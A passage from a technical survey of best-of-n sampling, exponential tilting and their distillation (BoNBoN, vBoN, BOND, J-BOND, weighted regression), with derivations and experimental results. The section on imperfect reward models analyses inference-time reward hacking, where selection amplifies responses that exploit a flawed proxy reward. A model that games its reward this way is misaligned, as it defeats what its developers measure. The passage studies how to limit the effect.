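Policies with similar win rates can still have different distributions. At n = 4, the tilt on u multiplies the reference probability of the best response by 4.95 and that of the worst by 0.036, while best-of-n multiplies them by 4 and zero. Beirami and colleagues give an example of a model with three possible responses, whose probabilities from worst to best are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-4 returns the worst response 0.8% of the time and the best 34.4% of the time. The tilt with the same KL divergence returns the worst response 4.1% of the time, about five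 times as often, and the best 40.8% of the time. The win rates are nevertheless close, at 0.717 for best-of-4 and 0.724 for the tilt.

Randomising n removes most of the remaining gap. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which sets n to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Averaging the best-of-n densities over this random n gives (μu + 1) exp(μ(u − 1)), which has nearly the exponential shape of the tilt. Because n is sometimes 1, a few low-ranked responses survive, as they do under the tilt. In the paper's numerical evaluation, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson exceeds the tilt's by at most 0.007 for any μ when the two policies have the same average quantile reward.

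To reach a win rate of 0.800, best-of-n needs a KL divergence of 0.636, Best-of-Poisson 0.618 and the tilt 0.617. But Best-of-Poisson uses more samples than best-of-n, an average of 4.7 per selected response compared with 4.

### One n, a different temperature for every prompt

These comparisons use the quantile reward. Most KL-penalised training aims at a target tilted by the raw reward, and under that reward the two methods differ. For a pass/fail reward, best-of-n preserves the relative frequencies among correct responses and among incorrect ones. It is therefore an exact tilt by the raw reward on each prompt separately, with β determined by how much it multiplies the odds of success. With n = 4, the odds rise by a factor of 156 on prompt A, from 4 to 624, and by a factor of 4.7 on prompt B. These factors correspond to β ≈ 0.20 and β ≈ 0.64.

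| Success rate of the reference policy | Success rate of best-of-4 | Implied β, n = 4 | Implied β, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.344 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.938 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

A fixed n therefore tilts most strongly on the prompts the model already handles well. On very hard prompts, it can multiply the odds by little more than n, so the implied β approaches 1/log n. Matching the target with β = 0.5 would take an n of about 2.1 on prompt A and 5.7 on prompt B.

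This is a disadvantage if success counts equally on every prompt. Averaged over the two prompts, best-of-4 has a success rate of 67.1% and a KL divergence of 0.215. A tilt with a common β of about 0.55 has the same average divergence but a success rate of 68.2%, because more of its divergence is on prompt B, where there is more to gain.

With graded rewards, the implied β depends on the spread of the scores. If a reward model's scores for one prompt were all multiplied by ten, the tilted target for that prompt would become far more concentrated, but best-of-n would select the same responses. Best-of-n discards useful information if a one-point difference means the same on every prompt. However, reward models trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt may not have a common scale across prompts, in which case ignoring the scale is safer.

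Best-of-n also falls further short of the optimum in raw reward than in win rate. If the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed, a tilt with a KL divergence of K raises the average reward by √(2K) standard deviations. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.636, at which the tilt raises the average by 1.13 standard deviations. Best-of-4 raises it by 1.03, about 9% less, whereas its shortfall in win rate was half a percent.

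### When the two become equivalent

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that best-of-n and the tilt of the raw reward converge as responses become long. Their proof makes the simplifying assumptions that the reference model draws each token independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward is a sum of per-token contributions. The number of samples must also grow exponentially with length, as n = exp(mδ) for m tokens and a KL budget of δ per token.

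Under these conditions, the reward of a long response is rarely far from its average. The best of exp(mδ) samples almost always reaches the reward level that a single sample reaches with probability about exp(−mδ). The tilted target with the same KL budget also concentrates at that level, so the two expected rewards agree in the limit.

The step from similar rewards to similar distributions needs neither assumption. Yang and colleagues show that if a policy's KL divergence from the reference model is no larger than the tilted target's, and its average reward is ε below the target's, then its KL divergence from the target is at most ε/β. This follows from the identity J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), and it applies to any method that comes close to the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

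In October 2026, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extended the equivalence to the case where the model and the reward link only adjacent tokens. This also covers any fixed context length if each "token" stands for a whole window of text. The equivalence means that the divergence per token between the two distributions tends to zero, but the total divergence may still grow with length.

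Neither theorem covers the common practice of keeping n fixed as responses get longer. A budget of 0.01 per token on a 1,000-token answer would require exp(10), or about 22,000, samples. But Yang and colleagues find close agreement in a much smaller case, with ten tokens from a three-word vocabulary and n ≈ 3, which suggests that the limit can be informative even when n is small.

### Other selection rules as tilted targets

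Best-of-n is one of many rules for choosing which samples to keep. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, treat them together under the name GRAFT (generalised rejection sampling fine-tuning). Their rules draw a batch from the reference policy and accept each response with a probability that increases with its reward and with its rank in the batch. Write a(x,y) for the probability that the rule accepts y, averaged over the other members of the batch. Accepted responses then follow

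π_ref(y|x) a(x,y) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) a(x,y)

This is the tilted target for the reshaped reward β log a(x,y), so every such rule exactly solves a KL-penalised problem. The normaliser is the rule's overall acceptance rate.

The lemma identifies the reward that a rule implicitly maximises, but it does not show that this reward is a good one to maximise. Any reweighting of the reference policy solves some KL-penalised problem, because one can always define the reward as the logarithm of the weight. β is also arbitrary, since multiplying β and the reshaped reward by the same positive constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

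For untied rewards, keeping the top k of m responses gives

a = Σ_{j=0}^{k−1} C(m−1, j) u^(m−1−j) (1−u)^j

where C(m−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m − 1. This is the probability that fewer than k of the other m − 1 responses score higher. For k = 1 it reduces to u^(m−1), and the reshaped reward is (m−1) log u when β = 1, in agreement with the formula for best-of-n. (Anil and colleagues write m log u in their text, but their own general formula gives m − 1.) The acceptance rate is k/m on every prompt. A rule that keeps all responses above a fixed reward has an acceptance rate that varies by prompt, and so does its normaliser.

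Rules with the same acceptance rate can still produce different distributions. Each rule in the next table keeps one response in four.

| Rule | KL divergence | Win rate | Win rate of the tilt on u at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| Top 2 of 8 | 0.832 | 0.833 | 0.840 |
| Everything in the top quarter | 1.386 | 0.875 | 0.908 |

As the batch grows, the rule approaches a sharp cutoff at the 75th percentile. Beirami and colleagues analyse a sampler of this kind, which draws responses until one reaches a threshold. If a fraction w of reference responses reaches it, the KL divergence is log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. The cutoff raises the win rate more per sample than best-of-n does, but less per unit of KL divergence. A trainer short of compute might therefore prefer the cutoff, while one worried about damaging the model's other abilities would prefer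 best-of-n.

### When the reward model is wrong

The optimality results above assume that the reward used for selection also measures quality. Suppose instead that, on prompt B, 1% of reference responses are wrong but exploit a flaw in the reward model, which scores them 2. Another 10% are correct and score 1, and the remaining 89% score 0. Best-of-n then returns a correct response only if the batch contains a correct response and no exploit, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.89^n. This probability is 0.33 at n = 4, peaks at 0.73 at n = 23, and falls to 0.53 at n = 64 and 0.08 at n = 256.

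This single peak is typical. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under best-of-n with a proxy reward that has no ties, the true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. Their tuning procedure, HedgeTune, searches for the peak using a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, so it requires some access to the true reward.

With tilting, the harm from this flaw depends on how much the reward overestimates the exploits. When they score 2, the highest success rate at any β is 0.35, at β ≈ 0.45, because the tilt amplifies the exploits exponentially. If they scored 1.1, the highest would be 0.83, at β ≈ 0.16. Best-of-n would peak at 0.73 in both cases, so tilting does better when the overestimate is small and worse when it is large.

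Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied how far the true reward of the selected response can fall below that of a better policy in the worst case. They measure the reward model's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true reward over responses sampled from the reference policy. Coverage, C, is the average ratio of the better policy's probability to the reference policy's probability, taken over the better policy's responses. No algorithm can guarantee a shortfall much below √C · ε.

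For best-of-n, their bound has one term that shrinks as C/n and another that grows as √n · ε. The growing term comes from rare responses with inflated scores. If a fraction 1/n of reference responses is overrated by √n · ε, the root-mean-square error is only ε, but a batch of n has about a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated response. Balancing the two terms gives a shortfall of order ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot improve on this rate in general, even with the ideal n. For ε = 0.001, the rates are 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best possible algorithm, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Best-of-n matches the optimal rate in ε if the largest probability ratio is bounded, which is a stronger condition than a bound on the average ratio.

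Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. The resulting policy multiplies the reference probability by max(0, (r − λ)/β), so the weight rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. The constant λ normalises the policy, and the algorithm estimates it from a batch of samples before running rejection sampling. The algorithm is guaranteed to achieve the optimal rate, and the guarantee does not weaken as n grows. In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of the new method did not fall. The criticism of best-of-n also applies to exponential tilting, which can miss the optimal rate for every choice of β.

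In March 2026 Adam Block, one of the same researchers, and Ved Sriraman published a partial rebuttal, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). They argue that average true reward is often the wrong measure because developers train most reward models on comparisons and evaluate most language models by win rate. They define the reward model's error as the rate at which it misorders pairs of reference responses. Under this definition, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor.

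The two results are compatible because the difficult cases for best-of-n in the earlier analysis involve rare responses with very high true reward, and missing those hardly changes a win rate. With pass/fail rewards, the success rate and the win rate differ only by a constant factor and offset, and both analyses find a well-tuned best-of-n near-optimal. Which result matters in practice depends on whether an occasional exceptional response is worth more than consistently good responses. Sriraman and Block also note that tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the chi-squared method in the earlier experiments, in quality or in the number of samples needed.

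They accept that a large n remains dangerous, and propose drawing N responses and returning one at random from the top N/M. As N grows, this approaches a cutoff that keeps the best 1/M of reference responses. M still has to be chosen, but the strength of selection depends on M alone, so extra samples no longer increase exposure to errors in the reward model. They also prove that the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than this rule on win rate.

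Another defence is to smooth the selection. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies how an imperfect reward model affects soft best-of-n, which picks among the candidates at random with exponential weights. The analysis converts both the true and the estimated rewards to quantiles, so a reward model that ranks responses correctly has no error, even if its scale is wrong. With these rewards, the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log(n / [1 + (n−1) exp(−1/β)]). As β approaches zero, this becomes log n, which is looser than the bound for best-of-n itself. The paper also bounds the loss in true reward and identifies conditions under which smoothing lowers that bound. A lower upper bound does not prove a lower loss, but the paper's experiments also suggest that smoothing helps, most of all when the reward model is poor.

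The quality of the reward model limits both tilting and best-of-n. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the gain in true reward that scales as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the KL budget and M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model. To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and trained smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and held for both methods. They recommend increasing the KL budget in proportion to log M. Because best-of-n has a KL divergence of roughly log n, this means increasing n only as a power of M.

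## Training a model to reproduce best-of-n

Best-of-n selection multiplies the compute needed for each answer by n for as long as the model is in use. Distillation moves that extra compute into training. The developer trains the model until a single draw from it approximately follows the best-of-n distribution, then generates one response per prompt.

### Supervised training on the winners

The simplest method draws n responses per training prompt from the reference policy, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes on it. With π_n again denoting the best-of-n distribution, the loss is

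L(θ) = −E_x E_{y∼π_n}[log π_θ(y|x)]

The winners are exact samples from the best-of-n distribution π_n, so minimising this loss minimises the forward KL divergence from π_n to the model. The loss needs no normalising constant because the samples already follow the target distribution. Each prompt contributes one winner, so all prompts have equal weight.

Meta trained its released Llama 2 models partly in this way. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) describes the Llama 2 procedure as repeated supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs.

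Supervised training on best-of-n winners makes poor use of its samples. With n = 8, seven of the eight responses never enter the loss, and their probability falls only indirectly, as the winners' probability rises. Gui and colleagues found that this training improved only marginally on the reference policy. When Amini and colleagues tried it with n between 10 and 600, the models moved too far from the reference policy for the reward they gained.

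A trainer can use some of the losing responses without changing the target. In a ranked batch of eight, the best member of a random subset of four is the top response with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.286, and the third, fourth and fifth with probabilities 0.143, 0.057 and 0.014. It is never one of the bottom three, so those get zero weight. Training on the other five, weighted by these probabilities, has the same expected loss as training on best-of-4 winners, and less noise than splitting the eight into two batches of four and training on the winner of each.

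### How many winners are needed

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse supervised training on best-of-n winners when the reward is the log-probability of the response under the reference policy. They call the goal sharpening: training a model to reliably produce y*(x), the reference policy's most likely response to each prompt. Sampling rarely finds this response if its probability is small, and computing it directly is intractable in the worst case.

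Suppose the trainer draws n responses to each of m prompts. Let q(x) be the reference probability of y*(x), let C be the average of 1/q(x) over prompts, and let |Π| be the number of policies that the model can represent. Training fails on a prompt if the fine-tuned model gives y*(x) a probability of 1 − δ or less. With probability at least 1 − ρ, and up to constant factors,

share of failed prompts ≤ log(|Π|/ρ) / (δm) + C log(2/δ) / n

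The term with m is the statistical error of maximum likelihood, which shrinks as the number of winners grows. The term with n covers prompts on which selection fails. A batch misses y*(x) with probability (1 − q)^n, which is at most exp(−nq). This can exceed δ/2 only if q is below log(2/δ)/n. Since the average of 1/q is at most C, at most a share C log(2/δ)/n of prompts can have a q that small.

To keep the share of failures below ε, the total number of draws must grow in proportion to C/ε². Huang and colleagues prove that, for fixed δ, no algorithm that only samples a fixed number of responses per prompt and evaluates their likelihoods can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Adapting the number of draws to each prompt reduces the dependence to 1/ε. For C = 10, δ = 0.25 and a selection failure rate of 5%, the bound requires 416 draws on every prompt, whereas 21 would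 be enough if y*(x) had probability exactly 0.1 on every prompt. The bound is higher because a fixed n has to be large enough for the rare prompts on which the best response is very unlikely.

A moderate δ is enough in practice. Once y*(x) has more than half the probability, greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, always returns it.

If the goal is to reproduce best-of-n, only the statistical error matters, and it depends on the number of prompts, not on n. With a fixed budget of draws, a larger n therefore leaves fewer winners to train on and makes the copy less accurate. The analysis assumes that some policy in Π matches the best-of-n distribution exactly. Under a similar assumption, Seamus, Raman and colleagues prove in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* that supervised fine-tuning on good responses outperforms best-of-n with a learned reward model on a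 simplified task of generating bit strings. Fine-tuning does better because its convergence rate worsens less as responses get longer.

Huang and colleagues also tested the idea on language models. Across seven models and six tasks, selecting the most likely of 50 samples often gave higher accuracy than greedy decoding. For some of these model-task combinations, they also fine-tuned on the selected samples, which produced a significant improvement.

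### BoNBoN: adding the worst response

BoNBoN, the training method of Gui and colleagues, also uses the lowest-scoring response in each batch. For untied rewards, the best-of-n density gives

log[π_n(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = log n + (n−1) log u(x,y)

where u is the quantile reward. Subtracting this expression for the worst response from the same expression for the best removes log n. The average of log u is −1/n for the best of n responses and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst, so the average gap is

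T_n = (n−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1))

This equals 1 for n = 2, 5.5 for n = 4 and 18.15 for n = 8. The loss for one prompt is

−α log π_θ(y_best|x) + (1−α) ( log[π_θ(y_best|x)/π_ref(y_best|x)] − log[π_θ(y_worst|x)/π_ref(y_worst|x)] − T_n )²

The squared term has the same form as the loss in IPO, a relative of DPO that fits the gap between two log-ratios to a fixed number. IPO users have to tune that number, but here n determines it.

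Gui and colleagues found the pair term much more data-efficient than supervised training. But used alone, it allows the probabilities of both responses to fall, as long as the worst one falls further. In their runs, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. The winner term prevents this. They set α to 0.005, which makes the two terms contribute about equally.

They describe best-of-n as the minimiser of both terms, but it matches the pair term's target gap only on average. Its gap varies from pair to pair, and the squared loss penalises that variation. For n = 2, the exact minimiser of the pair term is proportional to π_ref exp(2u), which has a win rate of 0.657, compared with 0.667 for best-of-2. Its expected loss is 1/3, while that of best-of-2 is 1. For any n, the minimiser raises the log-probability of high-ranked responses as much as it lowers that of low-ranked ones,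 a symmetry that best-of-n does not have. Minimising the combined loss therefore gives a compromise between best-of-n and the pair term's minimiser.

T_n also assumes that rewards have no ties. With a pass/fail reward and n = 4, the gap between a correct and an incorrect response should be 5.05 on prompt A but only 1.55 on prompt B, so a target of 5.5 is far too large on B. All four responses to prompt B are also wrong in 66% of batches. The choice of "best" and "worst" is then arbitrary, and the pair term trains the model to separate two equally bad responses.

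The experiments used the open model Pythia-2.8B with n = 8. The tasks were single-turn dialogue, with 106,754 training examples, and summarising Reddit posts, with 14,764 prompts. The experiments treated one reward model as the ground truth, using it both to rank the training responses and to evaluate the results. The baselines were supervised training on the best-of-n winners, DPO and IPO. DPO and IPO were run with several penalty strengths, on either the original preference data or the same best and worst responses as BoNBoN.

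BoNBoN had a better trade-off than all of them between win rate and change from the reference policy, measured by estimated KL divergence and by response length. In the dialogue comparison, BoNBoN, DPO and IPO models each beat the reference policy about 85% of the time, near the theoretical 89% for best-of-8. DPO and IPO settings with comparable win rates could nearly double the average response length. Making T_n five times larger or smaller generally gave either a lower win rate or a larger change in length. Because the judge was also the selector, these results measure how well BoNBoN imitates selection, not whether people would prefer its responses.

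### Variational best-of-N: the backward KL

Amini and colleagues reverse the divergence and minimise KL(π_θ ‖ π_n), averaging over responses from the model in training. Their method, vBoN, is named after variational inference, which fits a tractable distribution to a difficult one in the same way. They prove that the negative of this divergence is at least

(n−1) E_{y∼π_θ}[log F(x,y)] − KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

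where F is the fraction of reference responses that score strictly lower than y. Maximising this bound is ordinary KL-penalised reinforcement learning with log F as the reward and β = 1/(n−1). In their experiments, training on the bound worked about as well as training on the exact objective. They optimise with PPO.

The constant log n has no effect on training, since adding the same number to the reward of every response leaves the best policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning on the raw reward avoids computing Z(x) for the same reason. Unlike that method, vBoN has a target that does not depend on the scale of the reward, but it has to estimate a quantile for every response it scores.

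The estimate is the fraction of M reference responses to the same prompt that score lower. Amini and colleagues draw and score these M responses before training. The reward uses all of them, and changing n requires no further samples because n appears only as a coefficient. In a test with n = 10, preparation with M = 32 took ten minutes on one GPU, and the results were competitive with those for larger M.

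In their first experiment, they took a GPT-2 model already fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to write positive ones. The reward was a sentiment classifier's probability that the review was positive. They ran each method 32 or 33 times with different settings, then counted how many points on the Pareto front came from each. A run is on this front if no other run has both a better score and a lower KL divergence.

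| Method | Share of the front, win rate against KL | Share of the front, average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO on the raw reward | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Actual best-of-n did better than every trained model. The plots use the upper bound log n − (n−1)/n for the KL divergence of best-of-n, so its true advantage may be larger.

The second experiment tested summarisation with Pythia-2.8B, n = 100 and a separate 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as judge. vBoN had clearly higher win rates than PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and similar ones at 0.75 and 1. DPO and BoNBoN were competitive only at the two lower temperatures. This comparison doesn't hold KL fixed. The PPO runs used β = 0.05, which the paper describes as equivalent to n = 100, although the formula β = 1/(n−1) gives about 0.01. Some of vBoN's advantage might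 therefore come from weaker regularisation.

### Errors in the estimated quantiles

A small sample can give an estimated quantile of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. For a response at the tenth percentile, this happens with probability 0.9^16 ≈ 19% if the estimate uses 16 reference responses. The trainer then needs to set a minimum value for the estimates or fit a smooth curve to them. Amini and colleagues fitted an exponential curve in their summarisation experiment.

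Even when no estimate is zero, the logarithm of a noisy estimate is on average below the logarithm of the true quantile. This bias is largest for low-ranked responses and lowers their already low reward, so it should do little harm to quality.

Errors near the top matter more, because the objective multiplies log F by n − 1. With 200 reference responses, the estimate of F for a response at the 99th percentile has a standard error of about 0.007. For n = 100, the resulting error in log F is multiplied by 99, giving 0.7, which is enough to change the response's target probability by a factor of two. These errors largely average out over training if the trainer draws new reference responses at each step, but each prompt's error stays fixed if the trainer computes the quantiles once in advance.

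To find out how many samples are enough, Amini and colleagues compared estimates from M samples with estimates from 600 samples on 5,000 prompts. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two estimated distributions, detected a difference on 6.1% of prompts for M = 5, 1.1% for M = 100 and none for M = 250. These rates make the estimates look more accurate than they are. With five samples the test can detect only very large differences (the average gap in the detected cases was 0.63), and it doesn't account for the multiplication by n − 1.

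A learned model can replace the samples. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict the probability that a random reference response scores no higher than a given one, using a single reference response per prompt at each step. On a summarisation task with n = 8, this worked about as well as direct sampling. Unlike separate estimates, such a model can share information between similar prompts.

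### BOND: both divergences together

A small example shows how far the forward KL can spread a model's answers and how far the backward KL can concentrate them. Suppose that good answers to a prompt are either concise throughout or detailed throughout, and that answers mixing the two styles are poor. Under the target, 49% of answers are concise, 49% are detailed, 1% start concise and become detailed, and 1% do the reverse. Suppose also that the model has to choose the styles of the opening and the rest independently.

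The forward KL is lowest when each choice is 50/50, which makes half the answers mixed. The backward KL is lowest when each choice matches one particular style 97.6% of the time. About 95% of answers then have that style, 5% are mixed, and the other good style almost disappears. Real language models make less extreme errors because they condition each token on the earlier ones, but supervised training on winners still tends towards the first outcome and vBoN towards the second.

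BOND (best-of-N distillation), which Sessa and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, minimises a weighted average of the two, known as the Jeffreys divergence:

(1−w) KL(π_n ‖ π_θ) + w KL(π_θ ‖ π_n)

The forward part is supervised training on winners. For untied rewards, the gradient of the backward part is

−(n−1) E_{y∼π_θ}[ ∇log π_θ(y|x) ( log u(x,y) − (1/(n−1)) log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] ) ]

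REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, follows this gradient when the reward is log u and β = 1/(n−1). The constant log n again disappears because ∇log π_θ averages to zero over the model's own responses.

Mixing the divergences does not guarantee a result halfway between those they give separately. In the example with two styles, weighting the divergences equally still gives the 50/50 solution, and with w = 0.6 the model picks one style about three quarters of the time.

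Sessa and colleagues tested w = 0, 0.5 and 1 on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The policy was a T5 model, and the reward came from another T5 model that checks whether the article supports the summary. They used 16 reference responses per prompt to estimate quantiles and set n to 4, 8 and 16. Training with w = 0.5 reduced both the forward and backward KL, whereas optimising only one left the other higher. The average log-quantile with w = 0.5 was about as high as with the backward KL alone and higher than with the forward KL alone.

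### J-BOND: two samples and a moving anchor

A large n requires many samples for each winner and magnifies errors in the quantile estimates. Sessa and colleagues therefore distil best-of-n with a small n from an anchor policy, which starts as the reference policy and is then updated to follow the model being trained. On XSum, with n = 2 or 4 and the anchor updated every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising after the runs with a fixed n had levelled off, and the trade-off between reward and KL was essentially the same.

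J-BOND is the version they recommend for practice. It uses n = 2 and processes each prompt as follows:

1. Draw one response y from the current policy and two from the anchor.
2. Apply a supervised update on the better of the two anchor responses.
3. Give y a reward of −log 16 ≈ −2.77 if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise.
4. Apply a policy-gradient update with this reward, minus log[π_θ(y|x)/π_anchor(y|x)].
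5. Move the anchor's parameters a small fraction η of the way towards the policy's.

An optional extra KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the anchor. The two gradients have equal weight in the main experiments.

The crude reward in step 3 can replace log u because the policy gradient is linear in the reward, so only the reward's average over the anchor responses affects the expected update. This average is −2.77(1−u)². The constant makes it equal log u at the median, and the two are also close at the tenth percentile (−2.25 and −2.30). They differ more for very poor responses, because the average never falls below −2.77. With untied rewards and a fixed anchor, the policy that maximises this objective has a win rate of 0.676 and a KL divergence of 0.209 from the anchor, close to the 0.667 and 0.193 of best-of-2.

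This agreement fails when scores tie. The paper's main text applies the penalty when y scores strictly below both anchor responses, while the appendix applies it when y scores at or below both. On prompt B, best-of-2 multiplies the odds of success by 2.1. The main text's rule would multiply them by only 1.03, because it penalises an incorrect response only when both anchor responses are correct. The appendix's rule would multiply them by about 16. J-BOND therefore needs careful tie-breaking with pass/fail rewards.

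The main experiment fine-tuned Gemma 7B, an open Google model, on conversational prompts with η = 0.02. The baseline was REINFORCE on the raw reward with two samples per prompt and β set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did with any of these β values. The next table compares the best checkpoints of each method. The first three rows give the average score that Gemini, another Google model, assigned in comparisons with the named model, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. The other rows give benchmark scores.

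| Evaluation | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

The differences in conversation quality, which the training was meant to improve, are small. The largest gains are on GSM8K and GPQA. This may be because J-BOND did less damage to existing abilities, since it stayed closer to the reference policy for the same reward.

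Further runs on Gemma 7B tested individual parts of the method. Moving the anchor a little at every step gave the same reward as replacing it every 50 steps, but a much lower KL divergence. A weight of 0.5 on the backward part gave the best trade-off among the values tested (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1).

### Comparisons and later work

None of the three papers compares all three methods, and each finds its own method best. BoNBoN beat DPO by a wide margin in its original experiments but did much worse than DPO on film reviews. Sessa and colleagues report that J-BOND has a better trade-off than vBoN for n from 4 to 512, but their implementation of vBoN uses J-BOND's two-sample reward instead of accurate quantiles. At n = 512, the optimal policy for that reward has a win rate of about 0.985, the same as best-of-66. The runs with large n therefore tested weaker selection than best-of-n at the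 stated n.

*Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) uses two alignment methods for code generation, BoNBoN and DPO. It classes BoNBoN as reward-free. The training step doesn't use a reward, but something still has to rank the n responses.

*Beyond Static Best-of-N* (2026) applies best-of-n distillation to recommender systems, where the output is a list of items. It argues that a fixed best-of-n target limits how far the model can improve. It also argues that existing methods supervise too indiscriminately and lose gradient signal as training proceeds. Its method, BLADE, re-estimates the best-of-n distribution during training. J-BOND also addresses the limit of a fixed target, using a moving anchor.

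## Reward- and advantage-weighted regression and the missing normaliser

Best-of-n and its distilled versions avoid Z(x) by changing the target. Weighted regression trains on every sample from the reference policy and multiplies each log-likelihood by an exponential function of the reward. The exact weight for the tilted target is exp(r/β)/Z(x), but the standard algorithms use exp(r/β), sometimes after subtracting a baseline from the reward. These algorithms come from robotics and simulated control, where the state corresponds to the prompt and the action to the response.

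### From reward-weighted regression to relative entropy policy search

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, introduced reward-weighted regression (RWR) to train robot arms. They treat each motor command as a separate decision with an immediate reward and assume the distribution of states is fixed. Prompts and responses have the same structure.

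Their objective is the average of u(r), a positive, increasing function of the reward. They estimate it from samples, take the logarithm and apply Jensen's inequality. For any numbers q_i that sum to 1,

log Σ_i π_θ(y_i|x_i) u(r_i) ≥ Σ_i q_i log[π_θ(y_i|x_i) u(r_i) / q_i]

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first chooses the q_i that make the two sides equal at the current policy, then chooses the θ that maximises the right-hand side. The second step is maximum-likelihood training with weights q_i. Because the current policy generated the samples, its likelier responses already appear more often, and the weights reduce to

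q_i = u(r_i) / Σ_j u(r_j)

The sum in the denominator covers all states in the batch, so it scales every weight equally and does not affect the solution. The total weight of a state is therefore proportional to the average of u(r) in that state, which is Z(x) when u(r) = exp(r/β).

RWR's update is a correct step for maximising the average of exp(r/β) over all prompts and responses. This objective does not define a separate target for each state, so RWR has no normaliser to lose. With enough samples, and a model that can represent the starting policy, the step cannot lower the average. For a pass/fail reward, exp(r/β) is a linear function of the reward, so the average success rate cannot fall either.

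Applying Jensen's inequality to each prompt separately gives the weights exp(r/β)/Z(x) instead. A regression step with these weights cannot lower the average over prompts of log E_{y∼π}[exp(r/β)]. At the reference policy in the example, an extra percentage point of success on prompt B raises this average 3.7 times as much as one on prompt A, while RWR's objective rises equally for both. Leaving out Z(x) is therefore an error only if the aim is to fit the tilted target.

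For a positive cost c, Peters and Schaal use the weight τ exp(−τc), so τ corresponds to 1/β. After each round they set 1/τ to the weighted average cost, which makes the selection stricter as the policy improves. In a one-dimensional test, this adjustment made learning four times as fast. They also divided the robot's states into regions, each with its own linear controller and its own τ. Because the regions share no parameters, a difference in total weight between them does no harm. On a simulated three-joint arm, the learned commands were almost identical to the analytical optimum after about two hours of training.

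Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, started from a constraint. Their method, REPS, maximises the expected reward while limiting the KL divergence between the new joint distribution of states and actions and the observed one, q(s,a). The solution is

p(s,a) ∝ q(s,a) exp(δ(s,a)/η)

where η corresponds to β, and δ is the reward plus the expected value of the next state minus the value V(s) of the current one. One constant normalises this joint distribution. To obtain the policy, REPS divides p(s,a) by its total over actions in state s, so a normaliser for each state appears explicitly in the policy formula.

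REPS finds V by minimising a function that contains the logarithm of the average of exp(δ/η). When the states are prompts, the policy cannot change how often each prompt occurs, so each prompt must have the same frequency under p as under q. That requires Z(x) exp(−V(x)/η) to be the same for all prompts, so V(x) must equal η log Z(x) plus a constant. REPS therefore learns the soft value if V can take a separate value for each prompt.

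### The vanishing step in AWR

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) replaces the REPS optimisation of V with ordinary regression on observed returns. A return is the total discounted reward that follows an action, and the advantage of an action is its return R(s,a) minus V(s), the mean return from that state under the policy μ that generated the data. The derivation in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* has five steps:

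1. Write the improvement of a new policy over μ as the average advantage of the new policy's actions.
2. Take this average over the states that μ visits, since the data contain only those. The approximation is good as long as the two policies are close.
3. Limit the KL divergence of the new policy from μ. A limit in every state would be intractable, so the paper limits the average over states and then turns the limit into a penalty. As a result, all states share one β.
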